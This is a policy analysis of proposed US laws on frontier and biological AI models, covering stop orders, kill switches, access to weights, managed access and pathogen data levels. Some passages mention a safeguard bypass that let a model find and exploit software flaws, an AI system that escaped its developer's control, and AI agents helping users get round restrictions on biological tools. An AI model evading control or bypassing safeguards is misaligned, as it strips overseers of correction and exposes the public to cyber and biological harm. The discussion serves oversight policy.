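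The bill's program is meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who says that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough." Ho also wants the government to collect reports of harm after release.

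Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create a waiting period by giving the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before its release. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the developer would not need the government's approval or have to fix anything the NSA found. Unlike the June 2026 executive order, the bill would make access compulsory.

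A developer that skipped this step would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it didn't, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Withdrawing the model would do little if its weights were already public.

Warner's bill has the broadest definition of a covered model. It includes any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition has no compute threshold and includes systems that combine several models. It could therefore cover a small biological tool, a model that becomes dangerous after retraining, or two tools that are dangerous only together. The drawback is that a university laboratory might not know whether it had to send its model to the NSA until a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board worked out which capabilities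 count. The NSA is also an odd choice for judging biology, since its main expertise is in intercepting communications and securing computer systems. The bill's plans for testing deal mostly with the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

Another proposal would have allowed more time by creating an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

### Bills that let officials stop a model

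The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed stop order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development, its release or the company's internal use of it. The Secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as one that leaves a chatbot running for most customers but restricts its help with virology to verified laboratories.

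The Secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the company gets the chance promptly afterwards. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. The Secretary then makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to 90 more days, requires a new finding.

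If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide, and must issue any final order by April 15, when the provisional order expires. The final order could last until July 14. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose.

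Except for constitutional claims, the company can't go to court until the Secretary has issued a final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., then decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a lower bar for the government than having to prove its case. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, a court might never examine the facts behind it. A company could lose more than six weeks of business because of a mistake. The sponsors could reduce that risk by letting a judge review a provisional order after about ten days.

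The bill deals less well with a Secretary who does nothing. The largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed evaluators. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary may decline to act. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but can overrule. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing, with a copy to Congress, would make inaction harder to hide.

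Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also apply to modified copies of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but probably not someone acting independently who had already downloaded the weights.

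The other House proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

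This bill was a response to an AI system that got out of its developer's control. A shutdown would also stop a hosted chatbot from helping someone work on a pathogen, if officials found out in time, but it would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

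### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has written its own bill, which its representatives quietly took to lawmakers, according to an October 2026 Politico report recounted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

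Independent evaluators would examine the company and its models from time to time. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, and both use the word "imminent", but they differ over who decides whether to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension starts when the Secretary serves the order, and a judge later reviews whether the decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the department convinces a judge. Evidence that convinces the Secretary might not convince a judge, and even a successful case would take longer than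 an order from the Secretary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals would also stop other parts of the government from using different powers to suspend a model on these grounds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, since the government had forced two of its models offline a few months earlier. The rule is still worth considering because it would give every developer one known procedure, but it would also leave the public without a fallback if the Commerce Department failed to act.

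### Coverage of biological weapons and small models

Most of these proposals aim at the largest general-purpose models.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Does it name biological weapons? | Would it reach a small biological AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bar release until the developer takes part in testing | No | No, the threshold is 10^26 operations |
| Warner's bill | Examine the model for 21 days | No, but it covers risks to public health | Yes, if the model performs well at dangerous tasks |
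| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict the model by order of the Commerce Secretary | Yes | No, it covers only general-purpose models above 10^26 operations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown | Sponsors refer to catastrophic harm in general | Unlikely, since it targets the most advanced systems |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Block certain unsafe models | Cruz has cited biological threats | Unlikely, since it targets the most advanced models |
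| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to suspend the model | Yes | Unlikely, since it targets the most powerful models |

Whether a law names biological weapons affects what officials look for. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill asks the Energy Department to study a long list of dangers, including loss of control, deception by AI systems and harm to labour markets. It mentions "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist groups and other adversaries of the government. That would cover a terrorist group making a pathogen, but it is less clear whether it would cover a lone American graduate with no political aim. A department with limited staff could also spend most of its effort on the other dangers.

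An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, was more direct. It dealt only with extreme risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

Today's biological models fall far below the compute thresholds. More training compute alone would not bring a future version of Evo 2 under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers only models with a broad training dataset and a general range of outputs. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such condition, so it would cover a biological model that passed its compute threshold.

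The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which protects smaller companies from gradual expansion of the law. But developers keep getting more ability from less compute, so a dangerous general-purpose model may eventually fall below the threshold too, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. The sponsors could keep the protection for ordinary models and let Commerce add a short, separate definition for biological AI models with a capability of concern.

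### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Even without these laws, the government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a method, discovered by Amazon researchers, for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The method let users have the model find weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The stated concern was therefore cybersecurity, not biology.

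Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. According to Roll Call, the department barred only foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access nearly three weeks later, after the department lifted the controls.

The episode shows that the executive branch can act quickly with its existing powers, but that those powers are badly suited to the problem. The restriction depended on a user's nationality, though an American could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreigner. It cut off a French hospital as well as any foreign spy, and American customers lost access only because the company couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A stop order written for AI models could have restricted only the affected function until the company repaired the safeguard.

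In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's handling of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the oversight as unpredictable and the standards for judging a model's risk as opaque. The senators are partisan critics, but a company in Anthropic's position would have had trouble predicting what could trigger a restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to state the danger, what the company could do about it and when the order will end.

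The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat. Its ban on using other powers applies when the government acts substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could describe the next export controls as a way to keep valuable technology from rivals, and argue that the ban doesn't apply.

Export controls would work poorly against a biological AI model with open weights. Officials might delay publication if they acted before release, because publishing the weights would let anyone abroad download them, but after release the controls would achieve almost nothing.

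### What "imminent" would mean for a biological risk

The standard for issuing a stop order matters as much as who issues it. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model next month. The model was trained with well over 10^26 operations. In a laboratory trial, 25 percent of novices with the model complete the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those with only the internet. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine this result. The police and intelligence agencies know of nobody planning an attack.

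Suppose officials estimate a 2 percent chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills more than 50 people. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of at least one such attack within t years is:

1 − 0.98^t

This comes to about half a percent over 90 days, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, and about 18 percent over ten years. An official who takes "imminent" to mean that an attack is about to happen will look at the 90-day figure and conclude that the law does not allow an order. A "reasonable likelihood" standard would let the official consider the whole period in which people could use the weights. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so ten years is a fair period, and an 18 percent chance of mass deaths would probably justify a delay.

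The two standards lead to similar decisions in other situations. If intelligence officers learn that a terrorist group is waiting for the weights, the danger is both likely and imminent. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and watches for misuse, it can withdraw access later, so officials have less reason to act on a risk that builds up over years. The standards differ most when the weights will be open and the future attacker is unknown, a combination that matters a great deal in biology.

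The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for argument over whether a risk is imminent when an attack could be years away. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be near, but not necessarily the attack. A government lawyer could argue that publishing a model's weights creates the risk immediately, even if no attack follows for years. A company lawyer would reply that this reading makes every serious risk imminent and leaves the word with no purpose. Congress could settle this by stating that the risk from an irreversible release is imminent whenever the release itself is imminent.

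A standard of reasonable likelihood is also hard to apply because nobody knows the yearly chance of a major outbreak, and Parry's forecasters disagreed widely about it. If the true figure for the hypothetical model were 0.01 percent a year, the ten-year risk would be about 0.1 percent. Two reasonable officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial, and a company could not predict which conclusion it would face.

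A statute could let Commerce delay a model's release if tests show that the model gives substantial help with a listed capability of concern and that the planned safeguards would not reliably prevent that use. Testers can gather evidence on both points without forecasting an attack. Commerce could delay the invented model under this standard because users can strip the safeguards from open weights. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers once it had shown that the safeguards there worked.

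The stricter word "imminent" makes more sense for a model that people already use. Suspending it can interrupt the work of hospitals and laboratories, as well as the company's business, so officials should need a more urgent reason. Delaying the release of a small biological AI model usually does less harm, though a research group could lose a month to a rival. A delay of 30 days, renewable once if testers have found something specific, would limit the harm from a false alarm.

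### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and the House has not voted on it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Senate negotiations had stalled by late September. Cruz said his committee could take up a bill only in the session after the election, which leaves little time before the January deadline (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

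Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump has called the idea that AI could take over the world a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If every member voted, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

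Some Republicans may be open to a narrow power over biological risks. Cruz has named biological threats as a reason for his bill, and Republicans helped sponsor three of the proposals above. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

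Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act may make Republican votes harder to win. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues say it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These reported changes do not extend the bill to small biological AI models.

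Democratic leaders have not decided who will handle the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from them. Regardless, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, and could add a definition of biological AI models before the committees begin work.

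## Restricting model weights and who may use a model

A law can let people use a model while barring its developer from publishing the weights. These are separate decisions because publishing is irreversible and ends the developer's control over the model. Chan and colleagues note that developers often default to openness without deliberately assessing the risk.

Retraining can undo a developer's decision to leave out dangerous data, as it did with the original Evo. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The retrained model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A technique called weight locking makes retraining less effective, but in tests, informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities.

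A statute also has to define what counts as release. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) divide a model into its code, training data and weights. Publishing the code alone lets other scientists judge the method, but publishing the data as well lets anyone with enough computing power train an equivalent model. A ban that covered only the weights would therefore achieve very little for a tool like RoseTTAFold, which costs about $10,000 to train.

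### What scientists gain from open weights

After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 openly in 2021, other researchers built easier ways to use it, ran it on large numbers of proteins and adapted it to particular types of protein, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and a colleague built OpenFold, a version that others could retrain, and used it to study how such models learn. Even when trained only on alpha helices, one common protein shape, OpenFold could roughly predict another, the beta sheet. That experiment required retraining the model on different data, which researchers could not do through a web page.

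Public weights also help safety researchers. They made the Evo 2 retraining study possible, and its result is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust data filtering.

Open weights are free to download, which helps poorer laboratories, but running a large model takes expensive hardware. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted service can reach more people, since the host supplies the computers. That is true only if the host keeps the price low and the usage limits generous. A hosted service can also stop, as happened to users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, whereas a laboratory with its own copy can keep working.

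Researchers working on defenses also use these tools. A model that predicts how readily a new virus will spread can guide vaccine developers, though Carter and Butchello note that the same model could help someone design a more harmful variant. Restricting the model would slow both uses, and far more people develop vaccines than try to design harmful variants.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper describing it on May 8, 2024, without the code. Scientists could use the model only through a web server, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and later twenty. At twenty a day, a study of 10,000 protein pairs would take 500 days. The server also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists could not use it to test a newly designed drug.

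Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for the journal, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. On May 14, he and other scientists sent *Nature* an open letter, which Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes at length. They complained that nobody could verify the paper's claims, and that turning its outline of the algorithms into working code would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of the month.

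Security was probably not the main reason for the restriction on AlphaFold3, although the journal's editor said that biosecurity was among the factors the journal considers when deciding whether authors must share code. John Jumper, one of the model's lead scientists, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risk. The ASBMB opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* attributes the restriction to commercial interests. Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was already using the model to design drugs.

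The developers soon promised to release the code and weights to academics within six months, and did so by November 11, 2024, according to a note added to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights are still not openly available. Scientists must request them through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and the company decides at its sole discretion, aiming to reply in two to three working days. Users may not share the weights outside their organisation or use them commercially. Each file carries a unique identifier, which could help the company trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it but would not let the company recover it.

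The burden on universities is fairly light. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply to their requests within a few hours to a few days. The University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* page says that each user must request and keep a personal copy, so a group of twenty people needs twenty approvals and creates twenty copies that someone could steal.

Approval is quick because the form checks very little. Applicants give their name, country, email address, organisation and its website, and say whether they will share the weights with colleagues. They don't have to describe the research they plan to do. The system might therefore admit a university employee who intends harm, even though it keeps out a well-intentioned small drug company. These limited checks may be reasonable for a model whose developers consider the risk marginal. A law aimed at more dangerous models would need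 to require details of the project, and checking them would take longer than three days.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) is the usual source for how many biological AI models have safeguards. It reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had any. Villalobos and Atanasov counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and gave priority to recent models that were especially capable, large or influential.

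A larger survey from 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched academic databases and used language models to select relevant papers from roughly 34,000 candidates and extract the details. It found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of the models. The two surveys' results do not show a trend, because the second covered different models and no longer counted risk evaluations as safeguards.

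The 3.2 percent figure also overstates how common safeguards are among biological AI models, because more than half of the models with safeguards were leading chatbots. Without those chatbots, the share was 1.4 percent, or roughly 17 models.

The true share may be a little higher. Epoch AI's staff checked every model recorded as having safeguards, which would catch false positives. But they fully reviewed only 72 models, so they may have missed safeguards that the software overlooked in the others. The survey also misses most models that drug companies keep to themselves, and it did not test whether any safeguard works.

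Some tools, such as one that improves an enzyme for washing powder, may not need safeguards. Neither survey measured what share of models with a capability of concern had safeguards, which would be a more useful figure. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that voluntary practice will be enough. Only 2.5 percent of the models in the second survey had a documented risk assessment, so most developers have published no evidence that they considered whether a safeguard was necessary.

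### Options between open release and a ban

Legislators can choose from several restrictions that leave a model available to at least some scientists.

| Option | Who checks users | Cost to an academic laboratory | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Nobody, though an agency or the developer decides when the delay ends | Months of waiting, and perhaps losing a discovery to a rival | Someone else publishes an equivalent, or nobody uses the time to test the model |
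| Hosted service | The host, often by little more than an account | Fees or usage limits, and usually no retraining | People open several accounts, or the host misses misuse |
| Verified users | An employer or university vouches, and the host decides | Paperwork and a wait, with more difficulty for independent researchers | A trusted insider misuses the model |
| Separate levels for risky functions | The host, for the risky functions only | Little for ordinary work, more for work on pathogens | A dangerous request looks like an ordinary one |
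| Secure storage of weights | An auditor or agency checks the storage, and the institution checks its staff | Protected computers and people to run them | A thief or an employee copies the weights |

Delaying a model's release requires the least administration. It gives officials time to test the model and companies that make DNA time to update their checks. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers found that AI-designed sequences could escape such checks and disclosed the problem responsibly, after which revised checks detected far more of the sequences. A delay that isn't tied to such a task mostly just makes scientists wait.

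Hosted services usually work through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to a model on the host's computers. The host can keep records, enforce limits and withdraw the model. But limits on each account are easy to get around by using several accounts. One reader of Retraction Watch suggested getting a dozen students to log in to the AlphaFold server, which would cut the 500-day study to about six weeks.

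Carter and Butchello combine hosting with checks on users. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk and would allow fully open release only at the lowest. Above that, users would have to show that they are legitimate. The criteria would be stricter for riskier tools and looser for people who use a tool only through an API. The looser criteria would give developers a reason to host a model, because they could then offer it to more people.

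The framework draws on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents misuse. Its risk levels also need more work before a law could adopt them. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, wrote in early 2026 that the organisation would next define the levels clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes checks on users of biological AI models, similar to the rules that require banks to verify their customers and report suspicious payments. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other institution, which would confirm the person's identity and project. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust, compare the model's outputs with known pathogens, and look for use that didn't match the stated project. If someone developing an influenza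 vaccine generated sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would probably let the work continue. The same sequences from a user who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, would lead to a closer investigation.

Feldman and colleagues expect the system to add little work for scientists, who already need institutional approval for many experiments, but they cite no trial of it. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them, and a small university might refuse because it could lose its own access if a researcher it sponsored misbehaved. A mistake in the proposed list of banned users, which hosts would share, could also end a career. A statute could require hosts to tell people why they were refused and let them appeal.

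Vouching for researchers is least effective against insiders. The man investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory, so his employer would probably have vouched for him. Monitoring might catch such a person, but only if the dangerous work looks different from the approved work.

Separate levels for risky functions suit chatbots better than biological models. A chatbot can answer a student's questions about how viruses reproduce and still refuse to help make one more dangerous. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how well chatbots do this. The test distinguishes requests that a chatbot should always refuse from those it could allow for verified researchers. With a biological model, it is often easier to check the user than the output, because the host may see only a sequence of letters, and Feldman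 and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be harmful.

A developer can also publish only a small version of a model, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3. Students and reviewers can study how the small model works, while the developer keeps control of the more capable one. This approach fails if the small version is already dangerous or becomes so after retraining.

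Every option that keeps weights private requires secure storage, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one. Large AI companies can afford strong security, but Moulange and colleagues warn that many developers of biological tools have neither the money nor the expertise for it. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computers for hosting models with suitable controls. Congress could pay for a few shared facilities of this kind, which would be easier to inspect than hundreds of university servers.

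AI agents could weaken all of these controls. An agent might help a user rebuild a restricted tool or get round the restrictions on it, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting a tool and running basic checks on users would make it harder for chatbots and other automated programs to access it.

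A sensible default would be to offer the few biological models that an assessment finds dangerous through a hosted service for verified users. An institution that needed to retrain such a model could apply to hold the weights if it met a security standard. Models that pass the assessment could stay open.

### Comparable models from other countries

A national restriction loses much of its value once people can download a comparable model elsewhere. AlphaFold 3's lead over fully open models lasted about six months. In November 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which it had built in four months. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that it matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the team's experiments. A US defence programme that looks for treatments against new biological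 threats paid for part of the work.

The Chinese company ByteDance has since released Protenix, its own equivalent of AlphaFold 3. According to PyPI's *Protenix* page, Protenix-v1 came out in February 2026 with its code and weights free for commercial use, and earlier versions were public in 2025. ByteDance claims, based on its own tests, that Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 under comparable conditions. An American law that restricted AlphaFold 3 today would do almost nothing to keep this kind of tool from an attacker.

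The usual measurements of how far open models trail closed ones compare chatbots on general tests, such as mathematics and coding, so they should not be applied to biological models without separate evidence. The six-month lag for AlphaFold 3 is from biology, but it covers only one tool and one ability. Structure prediction also has many competitors, and a more specialised model might keep its lead for longer.

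National laws still reach a large share of the field. Epoch AI found that the United States and China together produced most of the biological models in its 2026 survey. Of the models whose developers it could identify, 29 percent involved organisations from more than one country. A bill should therefore state whether it applies when only one member of a team is American. It could also require American websites to stop offering dangerous foreign models, though users could look for them elsewhere and the websites might raise a free-speech defence.

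Export controls can stop a company from sending private weights to a foreign customer, but the company may be able to escape the Commerce Department's rules by publishing the weights to everyone. Moulange and colleagues found in 2023 that those rules exempted most software its owner had posted publicly online, as well as the results of "fundamental research", a term whose meaning was unclear. The State Department's rules had no matching exemption for internet publication. Congress would have to close this gap for export controls to stop an open release, and the controls would still not affect a model developed and published entirely abroad.

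How long a lead must last depends on what a restriction costs. A simple calculation treats both the benefits and the lost research as ending when a comparable model appears elsewhere:

net benefit = (h − s) × L − F

The restriction is worthwhile only if L is greater than F ÷ (h − s), where L is the length of the lead in months, F is the cost of setting up the restriction, h is the value of the harm avoided each month, and s is the value of the research lost each month.

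Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction avoids $3 million of expected harm a month, costs $1 million a month in lost research and takes $8 million to set up. The lead must last more than four months for the benefits to exceed the costs. A six-month lead, like AlphaFold 3's, would bring a net benefit of $4 million. If the lost research were worth more than the harm avoided, a longer lead would increase the net loss.

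Nobody can estimate h with much confidence, because forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a major outbreak. The formula also leaves out the value of preparing for a model's release. If DNA companies need five months to update their checks, a six-month lead could be worth much more than a four-month one.

AlphaFold 3's lead was short partly because its method and most important training data were public. The MIT team started from AlphaFold 3's approach and trained on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that scientists have built up over about 70 years. Rivals would find it much harder to copy a model trained on data that only a few laboratories hold.

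## Controlling the biological data used for training

Anyone can copy published code or rent computing power, but measuring how mutations change a virus takes a laboratory, money and expertise. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that controls on data may therefore be among the most effective ways to slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. They want to restrict access to a small class of new data about pathogens and leave the vast majority of biological data open.

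### What happened when developers left data out

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data, and the model did poorly on human viral proteins. ScienceBlog reports that it did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when the developers prompted it to write sequences for such viruses.

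Excluding viral data from Evo 2's training did not have a durable effect. A later study modified the model and gave it a modest ability to identify immune-evading COVID-19 variants. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the modified model also became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen in training.

Leaving data out of training works only while the developer controls the weights or outsiders cannot get the missing data. Evo 2 met neither condition, because its weights are open and many viral genomes are already public. Data controls are meant to keep outsiders from getting future data. If they worked, they would also make open models safer, since a user who removed a model's safeguards would still lack the data to train it to do something dangerous.

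### Five levels of data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type might add to a model's capabilities of concern. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Data covered, in broad terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open |
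| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | The same, plus identity checks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as spread and severity, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, with work inside a secure research environment |
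| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural forms, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | The same, plus screening in advance |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists run their code where the data is stored and never download the data. Someone checks the results before they are released. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England.

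AI training is harder to handle this way. A health researcher usually wants to take away a table of statistics, but an AI developer wants a model, whose weights contain what it learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data, so a vaccine team that trained a model on such data would have to keep using it inside the secure environment. They acknowledge that existing environments have not been shown to support large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

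The framework also depends on the assumption that a model would struggle to learn from sequences alone how a virus's genes affect its behaviour, because living systems are so complicated. It therefore treats data linking the two as the most dangerous kind. Nobody has fully tested this assumption, and some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If they improve enough, restricting the top levels will achieve much less. The experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 can't settle this, because the data they left out were sequences, which belong in BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add or remove other types of data and measure what changes.

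### Support for the idea

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of genetic engineering, and their conclusions shaped federal research rules. About 300 people attended an anniversary meeting in February 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The meeting led to 27 statements, known as entreaties, each endorsed by at least 10 percent of attendees. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the entreaty on AI.

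The endorsements substantially support the principle, but not these five levels, which Bloomfield and colleagues published later. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the entreaty's "data access levels" as a way to sort AI models by risk, and reports that the scientists who wrote the entreaty thought such levels would not be enough on their own. The entreaty itself, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, acknowledges that many possible safeguards do not exist yet or lack adequate testing. Russ Altman and Michael Imperiale, who helped lead the meeting's work on AI, also co-wrote the article that cites the endorsements.

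The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that advises Congress, supports controls on biological data as part of a plan to make the data easier to use. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a chapter of its April 2025 report, the commission recommends a single point of entry to the country's biological data, with stricter safeguards for more sensitive data. It is particularly worried about China, which it says collects public data from around the world while closing off its own.

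Pannu told Congress that scientists already accept limits on access to health records and genetic data, and that these limits haven't stopped rigorous research. This shows that access rules can work, but leaked pathogen data could do wider harm than a leaked health record, which mainly hurts the person it describes. Anyone could use the pathogen data to help train a model, and as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, nobody can recall it once it is on the open web. This is a reason to protect at least the most dangerous data more strictly than health records.

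### What a statute would have to settle

Congress would first have to decide who classifies the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify a project's data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the decision. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, gave Congress the option of having the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formalise the framework instead. That office already exists and could start sooner, but a new president could discard its work more easily than abolish a board created by statute.

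The rules also need to be clear enough that different committees reach the same answer. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise current research policies for having scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own definitions of the data levels use the same phrase, but they expect the board to replace it with specifics, such as the virus family, the trait and the amount of data.

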